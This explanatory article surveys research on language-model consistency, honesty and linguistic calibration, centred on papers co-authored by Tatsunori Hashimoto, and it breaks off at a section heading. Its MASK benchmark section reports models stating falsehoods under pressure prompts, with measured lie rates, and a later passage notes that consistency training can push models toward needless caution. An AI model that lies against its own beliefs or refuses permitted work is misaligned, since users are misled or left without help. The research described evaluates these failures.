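# Tatsunori Hashimoto's work on generator–validator consistency and linguistic calibration

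## Consistency, calibration and honesty in language models

Tatsunori Hashimoto, an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford University, co-authored two papers on whether people can rely on language models' answers. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, measured how often a model's assessment of an answer agrees with the answer it gave. In September 2023, for example, ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8 and then marked "7+8=15" as false. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to express its confidence in its prose so that readers could form accurate probabilities. Xiang Li was first author of the consistency paper, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, with Vaishnavi Shrivastava, Siyan Li, Percy Liang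 and Hashimoto. Neil Band led the calibration paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, with Xuechen Li, Tengyu Ma and Hashimoto, all at Stanford.

Tatsunori Hashimoto belongs to Stanford's statistical machine learning and natural language processing groups, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Tatsunori B. Hashimoto*. On his page *tatsunori hashimoto*, he says his research aims to use statistical tools to make machine learning systems, including large language models, "more robust and trustworthy".

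### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To get an answer, software feeds in the question, draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the same question can yield different answers on different runs.

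Developers shape these probabilities in stages. Pre-training adjusts the network's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which makes similar texts more probable. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example texts. The model writes its own, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes texts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Li and colleagues used fine-tuning, while Band and colleagues used fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

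A language model can learn to predict the next token without labels showing which sentences are true. When its training text contains little relevant information, it still assigns probabilities to tokens, and sampling from them still produces a fluent sentence. A hallucination is a false statement produced this way and presented as fact. According to Band and colleagues (2024), a model without the relevant knowledge either hallucinated with complete confidence or, in the case of a few strong commercial models, declined to answer. They count refusal as a loss too, because even an uncertain answer can be useful. For example, a doctor who reads that a patient has condition A with 60% confidence, and possibly B or C, can plan around that.

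### Four properties that come apart

An answer is true if it matches the world, regardless of what went on inside the model. "Canberra" is therefore a true answer to "What is the capital of Australia?", and "Sydney" is a false one. A model is honest if what it says matches what it believes, so a model that answers "Canberra" under neutral questioning but "Sydney" when its instructions favour that answer is dishonest. A model is consistent if its answers don't contradict each other. One that names Canberra as the capital and then rejects the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is inconsistent. Calibration applies only to a set of answers. Of all the answers to which a calibrated model assigns a 70% probability, 70% should be right.

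A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital and confirms it on every later check is perfectly consistent but wrong. If it also believes that answer, it is honest too. A true answer can be dishonest if the model believes the capital is Sydney but says Canberra because the user seems to want that. Two contradictory answers to the same question cannot both be right, so a contradiction proves that there is an error, while agreement proves very little.

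Calibration, too, is compatible with error. A model that gets one answer in twenty right is well calibrated if it assigns 5% confidence to every answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that calibration is also compatible with a kind of dishonesty, since a model could become well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. They count a model as honest only if it can put into words everything it represents internally and misrepresents none of it.

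### The difficulty of establishing belief

Of the four properties, honesty is the awkward one to check because doing so requires some independent access to what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test of about 1,500 items that measures honesty and accuracy separately. Each item contains a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%); a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false; and neutral questions about the same fact. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure prompt. One supplies a partial draft that already contains falsehoods and asks the model to continue it.

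The researchers use neutral questions to infer what the model believes without inspecting its internals. They ask each question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. Another language model records which position each response takes. If the answers agree, the model counts as holding that belief; if they conflict, it counts as having none. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief. The researchers assess accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts.

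Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). Among ten prominent models from early 2025 and before, the share of items on which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Those rates are a poor guide to current models. The separation between accuracy and honesty is the more durable result, since a benchmark that only checks facts would have ranked the larger models as more "honest".

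"Belief" here means a pattern of answers. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the debate over whether models believe anything in the human sense, and they count a model as believing whatever it says consistently when it is not under pressure. A model trained to repeat a falsehood in every neutral setting would therefore count as believing it, and this weakness carries over to the honesty score. The scoring also favors models that answer inconsistently, because the headline honesty score is one minus the rate of lies, and a model with no stable belief about an item cannot be counted as lying about it. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so more of their answers could count as lies, which may explain part of the negative correlation.

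There is some evidence that the test measures more than noise. After GPT-4o answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure, and its reports of whether it had lied agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases they compared. This agreement is suggestive, but the self-reports are also outputs of the same model.

Researchers can measure generator–validator (GV) consistency and calibration without deciding whether a model has beliefs or explaining what goes on inside the network. GV-consistency is whether the model's judgement of an answer matches what it was asked to produce, which they can check by comparing two of its answers. To measure calibration, they compare the model's stated probabilities with outcomes.

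### Calibration and expected calibration error

A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p, the statements to which it assigns p are right a fraction p of the time. Real forecasters miss this, and expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how much. Forecasts are grouped into bins of similar confidence, and each bin has a gap between its average confidence and the share of its statements that were right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of all the forecasts.

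Suppose a model makes 200 forecasts. It attaches 90% to 100 of them, of which 60 are right, and 50% to the other 100, of which 50 are right. The 90% bin has a gap of 0.30 and the 50% bin has no gap, so

ECE = (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.50 − 0.50| = 0.15.

A model can have an ECE of zero, the best possible value, without being a useful forecaster. In this example, 110 of the 200 statements are right. A model that assigned 55% to every statement would have an ECE of zero but would not help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigned 100% to the 110 right answers and 0% to the 90 wrong ones would also have an ECE of zero. Lin and colleagues therefore also reported the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), known as the Brier score. Lower is again better. The model that always assigns 55% scores 0.2475,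 and the model that separates right from wrong scores 0.

The choice of bins can change ECE substantially, so two ECE figures are comparable only if their binning is comparable. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, trained a network to predict whether a chatbot's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.018 with twenty bins and 0.20 with two. The researchers used the midpoint of each bin as its confidence, and the midpoint of a wide bin poorly represents the forecasts inside it.

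### Putting confidence into words

That predictor was part of a larger system. In a 2022 journal paper, Mielke and colleagues aimed to make a chatbot express the right amount of doubt. They called a model linguistically calibrated if the confidence or doubt in its wording matches the likelihood that its response is correct. Their definition applies to single answers, such as a reply to a trivia question.

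The test case was BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot that conversed well but answered trivia questions poorly. It got 4.8% of the test questions right, yet it answered about 29% of them confidently. To correct this overconfidence, a predictor first used the question, the answer and the chatbot's internal states to estimate the probability that the answer was right. A fine-tuned version of the chatbot then rewrote the answer in a confident or doubtful tone to match that estimate. The rewrite was meant to leave the answer's content unchanged.

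Among the answers that human raters judged confident, the share that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, mostly because the repaired chatbot hedged more. Of 3,793 test answers, the original chatbot gave 1,062 confidently and the repaired one gave only 72. These figures imply that the number of answers both confident and right fell from about 145 to 28, while overall accuracy barely moved, at 5.1%. The repaired chatbot misled people far less often, but it also expressed doubt about most of the answers it got right.

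Lin and colleagues had a single model state its own confidence. They argued that token probabilities are a poor measure of confidence in a claim because they apply to particular wordings. If a claim can be worded in many ways, its probability is split among them, so each wording may look unlikely even if the model makes the claim every time. They therefore fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, to add a confidence level such as "61%" or "medium" after each answer to an arithmetic question. The roughly 10,000 training examples came from tasks such as addition, subtraction and rounding, and the label on each was the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 had answered correctly.

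Lin and colleagues then tested GPT-3 on unfamiliar kinds of question. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its stated confidences had a Brier score of 0.220, better than token probabilities (0.374) and a constant guess (0.341). On multiplication and division, the stated confidences scored 0.155, about the same as the constant guess (0.153) and worse than token probabilities (0.104). They concluded that GPT-3 could express calibrated uncertainty and stay moderately calibrated on new material. However, "10 × 10" would get a low confidence label in training if the model got most two-digit multiplications wrong, so the training rewarded the model for recognising which kinds of question are hard. The results are weaker evidence that it can tell a good answer from a bad one among questions of the same kind.

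In an earlier paper, *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 expressions of certainty, doubt or sourcing to trivia prompts, so that the model had to complete a sentence beginning "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". If such phrases affected models as they affect people, the confident openings should lead to right answers at least as often as the doubtful ones.

"Navigating the Grey Area" found that GPT-3 answered more accurately when the prompt expressed doubt than when it expressed certainty, by 47% to 40% over four sets of questions. Much of the gap came from verbs such as "realize" and "know", which presuppose that what follows is true. On a set of questions about capital cities, "We realize it's" brought accuracy down to 14%. On trivia questions, doubtful phrasing led to higher accuracy than confident phrasing in all but the smallest of the six models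 tested, though in GPT-4 the difference was small (82% with doubt and 79% with certainty).

Numerical expressions of confidence were also poorly calibrated. After the phrase "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 correctly answered 57% of the questions in one set, and the expected calibration error of such phrases ranged from 0.30 to 0.50. The tests used only 50 questions per set, but errors that large are hard to attribute to sampling.

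To look for an explanation, Zhou and colleagues examined the kind of text that models train on. In posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer websites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. People who ask for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people who know the answer often soften it out of politeness. A model that learned these habits would associate confident phrases with people who lack the answer. The counts fit this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody retrained a model on altered text to see whether the effect went away.

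The experimenters chose the phrases in these tests, so the results show how models respond to someone else's confidence, but not how well they can express their own. Zhou and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to get models to express their own confidence, and found that methods that work for numerical confidence worked poorly for verbal expressions. The following year, Band and colleagues took up the problem for whole paragraphs containing many claims, and defined success by the forecasts a reader makes after reading them.

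## Generator–validator consistency: whether a model accepts its own answers

ChatGPT's contradictory answers about 7+8 were responses to two kinds of query. A generator query asks a model to produce an answer ("What is 7+8?"). A validator query asks the same model to judge whether an answer is correct ("7+8=15, True or False?"). People mostly use models as generators, but developers also use them as validators, to grade other models' text or to supply rewards in training.

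### Defining and measuring agreement

One way to measure how often the generator and validator agree is to have a model answer questions, show it each answer, and count how often it labels the answer "correct". Li and colleagues call this the naive definition because a validator that labels every answer "correct" would score 100%.

They fixed this in two ways. For three of their six tasks, they randomly ask the generator for either a right answer or a wrong one. The pair counts as consistent only if the validator says "correct" after a request for a right answer and "incorrect" after a request for a wrong one. For the other three tasks, the validator chooses between options A and B, which they shuffle. Either way, a validator that ignores the content scores 50%. If it says "correct" (or "A") a fraction q of the time, it is consistent with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½.

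Because of the random request, GV-consistency depends partly on whether the model can do what the prompt asks. Suppose the prompt asks for a wrong answer, the model gives the right one by mistake, and the validator correctly calls it right. That pair counts as inconsistent, although the model's two statements don't contradict each other.

The table shows the percentage of consistent pairs on each of the six tasks for three of the four models that Li and colleagues tested in June 2023.

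| Task | Request to the generator | Question to the validator | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A right or a wrong answer to a problem such as 89541 − 9374 | Is this computation correct? | 67.7 | 75.6 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | Change one number in 4×19 + 3×11 so that the result is (or is not) 52 | Does the new expression equal 52? | 66.0 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
| Harmful questions | A harmless or a harmful reply | Is this text harmful? | – | – | 51.6 |
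| Persona | A text true to a given persona, even if the task conflicts with it | Which of two personas wrote this? | 79.6 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| Trivia | One right and one misleading answer | Which one is right? | 89.6 | 95.3 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer | A rewrite in a given style, such as humorous | Which version fits the style better? | 92.6 | 94.3 | 74.6 |
| Average | | | 79.1 | 75.8 | 59.9 |

Alpaca-30B, an open model, was close to chance on four tasks. The averages for the GPT models leave out the harmful questions, which those models always answered with the same stock reply.

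GPT-3.5 beat the stronger GPT-4 because of the persona task. When GPT-3.5 was given the persona of a gun-control advocate and asked to praise the Second Amendment, it would often reply that someone with that persona couldn't write such a text. That refusal names the persona, so the validator can hardly get it wrong. Without this task, GPT-4 averages 81.8% consistency and GPT-3.5 79.0%. Refusing is the intended behavior when persona and task conflict, but GPT-3.5's lead is weak evidence of how well it judges ordinary answers. The task is also somewhat noisy. Li and colleagues read 40 of the conflicting examples and found that in 22.5% of them a text could reasonably satisfy both the persona and the task.

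### Newer models

Those models are long out of date. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran twelve generate-then-judge tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models averaged 0.89 when they gave an example of a concept and then judged whether the example was valid. In a harder test, each model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to solve the rewritten question. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 on this test and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with standard errors of about 0.15.

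The tasks are too different from those of 2023 to show a trend, but they show that inconsistency was still common in the leading models of late 2025. Rescaling for chance is also a weaker safeguard than a random request, because a model that agrees with everything still gets a perfect score if "yes" is always the consistent verdict. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a habit of saying yes.

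Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, checked both generation and validation against the truth. They asked GPT 5.4, at a low reasoning setting, about the final scores of NBA games from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If its own wrong answers were as easy to reject as the researchers' wrong scores, it would accept only 46% of its own answers (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.12), and about four in five of the answers it rejected would be wrong. The real figures are probably less favorable, since a model's own mistakes look plausible to it. Even so, the inconsistency would be useful here, and forcing the validator to agree with the generator would discard knowledge. More reasoning didn't close the gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong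 statements.

### Consistency fine-tuning

Li and colleagues' method, consistency fine-tuning, doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers. They collected a model's responses to many generator queries, then its verdicts on those responses, and kept only the pairs in which the two agreed. They fine-tuned the model on both the responses and the verdicts in those pairs. The improved model produced a new, larger set of agreeing pairs, which they used to fine-tune the original model. They did this for three rounds.

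Alpaca-30B's consistency, averaged over the six tasks, rose from 65.1% to 85.9% after one round of training, 93.0% after two and 94.1% after three. The starting figure is higher than the 59.9% in the table above mainly because the researchers had added step-by-step reasoning to the prompts for the two arithmetic tasks. The paper's abstract measures the gain from 60%, which overstates the effect of training by about five points.

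Filtering out the inconsistent pairs was essential. When the researchers trained on all the pairs, consistency was only 63.4%. When they kept all the pairs but labeled each as consistent or inconsistent, then prompted the model with the "consistent" label, it was 69.1%. The gains from filtering also carried over to new material. Consistency rose from 71.4% to 86.1% on one set of trivia questions after training on another, and from 65.9% to 87.1% on 12 writing styles after training on 40 others.

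It's less obvious why the answers should become more accurate. In the first version of the paper, from October 2023, Li and colleagues reasoned that answers on which generator and validator agree are more likely to be correct. A simple model shows when this works. Suppose the generator is right with probability g, the validator is right with probability v, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of agreeing pairs in which both are right is

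gv / (gv + (1 − g)(1 − v)).

On arithmetic, Alpaca-30B's generator was right 66% of the time and its validator 72%. With those rates, the formula gives an accuracy of 83% for the pairs that agree. Li and colleagues found 83% for the generator's answers in those pairs but 91% for the validator's verdicts, so the formula is only roughly right. Training on the pairs that agree shifts the model toward its better answers.

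The formula exceeds g only if v is above one half, so a validator that is right less than half the time doesn't help. In the smaller Alpaca-7B, the validator was right 40% of the time on arithmetic, and filtering raised the accuracy of the generator's answers only from 39.3% to 42.7%. The assumption about unrelated errors matters even more. If the network has learned something false that affects both its answer and its verdict, the two agree, so the pair passes the filter and becomes training data.

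### How much accuracy improved

The paper reports the average accuracy gains inconsistently. The abstract gives 16% for the generator and 6.3% for the validator, figures that already appear in the 2023 version, while the main text gives 14% and 8.5%. Averaging the results for the individual tasks gives these gains over the original Alpaca-30B, in percentage points:

| | Generator, all six tasks | Generator, without persona | Validator, all six tasks | Validator, without persona |
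|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 12.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Round 2 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Round 3 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 6.6 |

The 14% in the text fits round two and the 8.5% fits round three, but no round matches the abstract. The persona task alone accounts for about half of the generator's total gain in the first two rounds and 70% in the third. The generator gained about one point on trivia and ended slightly below where it started on style transfer. For the persona, style and harmful-question tasks, the generator's "accuracy" is a GPT-4 rating.

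The validator improves less than the generator, but more evenly. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation that when either the generator or the validator is much stronger, the pairs on which they agree mostly reflect the stronger one's ability, and only the weaker one has something to learn.

### From agreement to correctness

Consistency sometimes rose while accuracy fell. In plan arithmetic, the generator's accuracy rose from 0.441 to 0.631 in the first round and then fell to 0.475 by the third, while consistency rose from 82.4% to 97.0%. Most of the first-round accuracy gain on this task was lost, although Li and colleagues write that later rounds keep accuracy at a similar level. In Alpaca-7B, the generator's trivia score fell from 62.6 to 50.4 as consistency rose from 68.5% to 75.6%.

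The result also depends on the form of the validator query. With a choice between two answers, Alpaca-30B's consistency on trivia rose from 79.9% to 96.4%. When the researchers instead asked a True/False question about a single answer, it rose only from 51.3% to 54.5%, which is hardly better than guessing. A choice between two answers requires only that the model prefer one of them, whereas a True/False question requires it to accept the right answer and reject the wrong one. When Davidson and colleagues taught open models invented facts and then updated versions of them, the models confirmed both the old answer and the new one, a contradiction that a two-way choice would hide.

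Li and colleagues answer these points in their appendices. They note that the average of generator and validator accuracy rose on every task they tried with the smaller models, and that every round with Alpaca-30B improved on the original model in both this average and consistency. They add that users can choose which round to use, trading some correctness for consistency. They also describe the True/False results as showing a similar trend, though the effect is a fifth of the size of the other. But the average can rise while the model's answers get worse. On trivia with Alpaca-7B, it rose from 0.612 to 0.628 only because the validator gained more accuracy than the generator lost.

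Work on newer models supports the same distinction. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions and repeated each one with changes such as new wording or reordered options. This tests whether a model repeats an answer, not whether it accepts it. Consistent answers were wrong 5.8% of the time and inconsistent ones 34%, so consistency did indicate accuracy. But since about 90% of all answers were highly consistent, 60% of the wrong ones were too. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer every time, so a filter that checks only for agreement can't catch the error.

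Mancoridis and Hitzig even found a relationship in the opposite direction. After adjusting for scores on a medical exam, the more consistent of their ten models repeated more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes. Ten models is a small sample, and within a model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes about that concept. The link also weakened substantially without one test, in which a model gives an incomplete explanation and then judges it. A model that tends to approve of whatever it reads would look consistent on that test and would also overlook missing safety advice, which could explain the result even if consistency itself does no harm.

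Training only for agreement can also make a model too cautious to be useful. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models to be consistent in many respects, but warn that a model can satisfy a consistency measure by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. GPT-3.5's refusals in the persona task show that a cautious reply can easily get a good score. Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency with ordinary training that rewards helpful, specific answers, or limiting how far the model can drift.

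### Agreement across all possible answers

Li and colleagues checked only the answers a model produces. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) argued that this misses much of the disagreement, because a model used as a judge has to assess answers it would rarely produce. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, accepts that a poodle is a mammal but is unlikely to complete "Poodles are a kind of" with "mammal". Its most likely completion for "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", yet it rejects the claim that olives are fruits.

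Their measure gives every candidate answer two scores. The generator score comes from the probability of the answer after the question, and the validator score comes from the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" when the prompt asks whether the answer is right. Consistency is the correlation between the two scores, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The training method, also called RankAlign, takes two question-and-answer pairs at a time. If one pair has a clearly higher generator score, training pushes the validator to give that pair the higher probability of "Yes".

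RankAlign raised the correlation by 0.32 on average. On questions about categories, such as the poodle example, Gemma-2-2B went from 0.76 to 0.94 with little loss of accuracy. But as with consistency fine-tuning, a model could become more consistent and less accurate. On trivia, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank in the generator's ranking fell from 0.53 to 0.10, though the losses were much smaller with Llama models. On a task about finding synonyms in context, the share of candidates that the generator's ranking classified correctly fell from 77.7% to 51.1%.

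In July 2026, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that generator and validator scores shouldn't always match. Asked for an example of a noble gas, a model can correctly name any of seven elements. A good validator accepts both helium and oganesson with near certainty, but a generator can't give both a probability near 1, because its probabilities have to add up to 1. It will name helium far more often. A low generator score may therefore mean that an answer is wrong or merely that people rarely say it.

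Their method, FLORA, corrects for this by asking for a wrong answer as well. The corrected score is

log P(answer | request for a right answer) − log P(answer | request for a wrong answer).

Suppose a model's validator assigns a 99% probability to helium being a noble gas, and the same to oganesson. Suppose also that the model generates each name with a probability equal to the chance that the element fits the request times the word's frequency, which is 0.4 for helium and 0.001 for oganesson under both requests. Asked for a noble gas, the model generates "helium" with probability 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396. Asked for an element that isn't one, it generates "helium" with probability 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. The ratio is 99, which matches the validator's odds of 99 to 1. For oganesson the probabilities are 0.00099 and 0.00001, and the ratio is also 99. The word's frequency cancels out exactly only if it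 is the same for both requests, an assumption the researchers consider reasonable but can't check directly.

Even without training, the correction raised the correlation for Gemma-2-9B on category questions from 0.32 to 0.48, so part of the apparent inconsistency came from how it was measured. The chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one also rose, from 67% to 81%.

FLORA then trains the generator to rank answers as the validator does, the reverse of RankAlign. It also adds some examples with known correct labels, which Li and colleagues' method did not need. The researchers tested FLORA on category questions, Python programming and instructions with strict formatting rules, and compared it with earlier methods, including a modified form of consistency fine-tuning. The largest gains were on programming with Gemma-4-31B, where the correlation reached 0.76, against 0.49 for the best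 earlier method. Correct programs outscored incorrect ones 94% of the time, against 87%. The validator's accuracy rose on programming and formatting, and fell by up to about two points on category questions.

But FLORA only roughly tied with RankAlign on category questions, and on programming with Qwen-3.5-9B, ordinary fine-tuning separated right from wrong programs better than FLORA did (94% against 89%). On the formatting task with Gemma-2-9B, subtracting the log-probability under a request for a wrong answer left the trained model at 61%, below the untrained model's 78%. A simpler variant, which subtracts the log-probability of the text without any question, reached 85%. Rodriguez and colleagues scored fixed sets of candidate answers throughout, and did not show that the answer a model would give its user becomes more accurate.

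## Linguistic calibration: definition and training method

A trivia answer is right or wrong, so researchers can compare the confidence in its wording with how often such answers are right, as Mielke and colleagues did. A paragraph is harder to assess because it can contain several claims. A clinical note, for example, might give a diagnosis, a time of onset and a prognosis, each with a different degree of confidence, and some may be right while others are wrong. The note as a whole then has no single level of confidence to compare with one overall result.

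Band and colleagues avoided this problem by calibrating what people conclude from the paragraph. Someone reads a text, later faces a particular question, and estimates how likely each possible answer is. Those estimates are probability forecasts, which statisticians have long known how to assess.

### Calibrating the reader's forecast

In their example, a doctor sends a language model an open-ended query q, such as a request for a clinical note, and the model writes a text z. Later the doctor faces a question x, "What is the correct diagnosis?", whose answer is y. The doctor's forecast, f(x, z), gives a probability for each possible answer, such as 20% for condition A and 80% for condition B. The reader is the function f, which turns a question and a text into these probabilities.

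A model is linguistically calibrated with respect to a reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated across the questions, texts and answers that come up. For a text that makes a single claim, this reduces to the definition Mielke and colleagues used.

The definition comes in several strengths. Distribution calibration, the strictest, applies to the whole list of probabilities:

P(the answer is y | the forecast is p) = p_y, for every answer y and every forecast p.

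Take all the cases in which the reader forecasts 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C. A has to be right in 60% of them, B in 30% and C in 10%. Confidence calibration checks only the answer the reader thinks most likely:

P(the top answer is right | its probability is β) = β, for every β.

If B were right in 10% of those cases and C in 30%, the forecasts would fail the strict test but could still pass the weaker one, because A would still be right as often as forecast. Band and colleagues compute expected calibration error in a way that measures only the weaker property.

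Calibration in this sense depends on both the model and the reader. Suppose a model writes "it is probably condition A" in cases where A is right 70% of the time. Readers will be calibrated if they take "probably" to mean 70%, but not if they take it to mean 90%. Even a useless model can count as calibrated with some readers. If a doctor ignores the notes and always forecasts how common each condition is among such patients, the forecasts are calibrated whatever the model writes. The training objective therefore also needs to reward informative text.

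### From calibrated forecasts to better decisions

Ideally, Band and colleagues would have trained the model on the outcomes of users' real decisions, but it is hard to trace how what someone learns from a text affects their later decisions and the results, so they used calibration as a proxy. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which Tengyu Ma also co-authored, provides the justification.

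Suppose that treating a patient for the wrong condition carries a loss of 10, treating the right one carries no loss, and a further test that settles the diagnosis carries a loss of 3. If the note gives condition A a 90% probability, treating for A has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the doctor treats. But if the note is overconfident and A is right in only 60% of such cases, the average loss from treating is 0.4 × 10 = 4. With a calibrated note, the doctor would have ordered the test instead, for a loss of 3.

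The general argument runs as follows:

1. The user knows what each action would cost under each possible answer, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast.
2. The forecasts are distribution calibrated, so among all cases with the same forecast, each answer is right as often as the forecast says.
3. Any rule that turns forecasts into actions picks the same action in all of those cases. Its average real cost therefore equals the cost that the user would calculate from the forecasts alone.
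4. By the first premise, the user's own rule has the lowest calculated cost. Since calculated and real costs are equal, it also has the lowest real cost.

Users with calibrated forecasts thus know in advance the average loss from their decisions, and no other way of acting on the same forecasts would reduce it. Both guarantees apply only to averages, not to individual patients.

Confidence calibration gives the same two guarantees to a narrower group of users. Zhao and colleagues proved this for people who either commit to an answer or say "I don't know", provided that the loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for every wrong answer, and a fixed value between 0 and 1 for "I don't know". The doctor's problem has this form, since dividing the losses by 10 gives 1 for any wrong treatment and 0.3 for the test. The doctor should treat when the top probability is above 70%, and with confidence-calibrated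 forecasts no other threshold would give a lower average loss.

The guarantee no longer holds when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the reader forecasts 60/30/10 for A, B and C, but the true frequencies are 60/10/30, as in the earlier example. Overlooking B now carries a loss of 5, and overlooking A or C a loss of 10. According to the forecast, treating for A has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.5, which is less than the loss from ordering the test. The true average loss is 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.5, so the doctor should have ordered the test.

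Zhao and colleagues also tested recalibration on a network that sorts images of skin lesions into seven categories. For a hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment, the actual loss was generally much higher than the network's probabilities implied, and recalibration nearly eliminated the difference. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions, though, recalibration reduced the actual loss only slightly, so its main benefit was a more accurate estimate of that loss.

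### A score that favors honest forecasts

To train a model this way, Band and colleagues needed to score each forecast once the answer was known. A scoring rule does this. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Band and colleagues chose the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper:

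S(p, y) = log p_y.

This is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the right answer. The best possible score is 0, for a probability of 100%. A probability of 50% scores −0.69 and 1% scores −4.6.

Suppose the true probabilities of A, B and C are 60%, 30% and 10%. Reporting them honestly gives an average score of

0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1 ≈ −0.90.

Reporting 90/5/5 instead gives

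0.6 log 0.9 + 0.3 log 0.05 + 0.1 log 0.05 ≈ −1.26.

Exaggerating raises the score a little when A is right and lowers it far more when A is wrong. A simpler rule, which uses the probability given to the right answer as the score, would reward exaggeration. Honest reporting would average 0.46, reporting 90/5/5 would average 0.56, and claiming to be certain of A would do best, at 0.60. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this kind of score is not proper "despite its intuitive appeal".

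The log score depends on knowledge as well as calibration. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that any strictly proper score splits into three parts: how uncertain the outcomes are, how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes, and how well calibrated the forecasts are. If three conditions occur in 60%, 30% and 10% of patients, a calibrated model that reports those frequencies for every patient scores −0.90 on average, while one that always assigns probability 1 to the correct condition scores 0.

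The score's optimum is the true distribution of answers. A trivia question usually has one right answer, so the optimum is to assign that answer 100% probability every time, which no real model can do. Band and colleagues acknowledge that proper scoring rules don't guarantee that a model short of the optimum is even confidence calibrated. They rely instead on experience with classifiers, where training on such scores usually works.

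Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, offer a reason why training on a proper loss might produce calibrated forecasts. They proved that if no smooth adjustment to the forecasts would improve their score much, the forecasts are close to calibrated, by a measure suited to such adjustments. For example, if lowering forecasts near 90% to about 75% would clearly raise a model's score, an easy improvement is still available to training. Experiments are needed to show whether reinforcement learning on whole paragraphs finds all such improvements.

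### Summary distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a model that already expresses some confidence, because it can only reinforce what the model already does. Band and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and first taught it to express confidence in a stage they call summary distillation.

The questions came from TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions with answers. A commercial language model turned each question into a request for a paragraph. For instance, a question whose answer is *Treasure Island* became a request to write about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel.

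Llama wrote eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests. Claude 2, a commercial model from Anthropic, then merged each set of eight into one paragraph, which stated its confidence in each claim based on how often the claim occurred. If six of the eight named *Treasure Island*, the merged paragraph might give that title a 75% chance. It could also express confidence in words, such as "I am fairly sure". Band and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the requests and merged paragraphs, so that it learned to write such a paragraph in one attempt.

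The merging step involves no check against the right answer, so a misconception that Llama repeats in all eight paragraphs comes out as certain.

### Reinforcement learning with a surrogate reader

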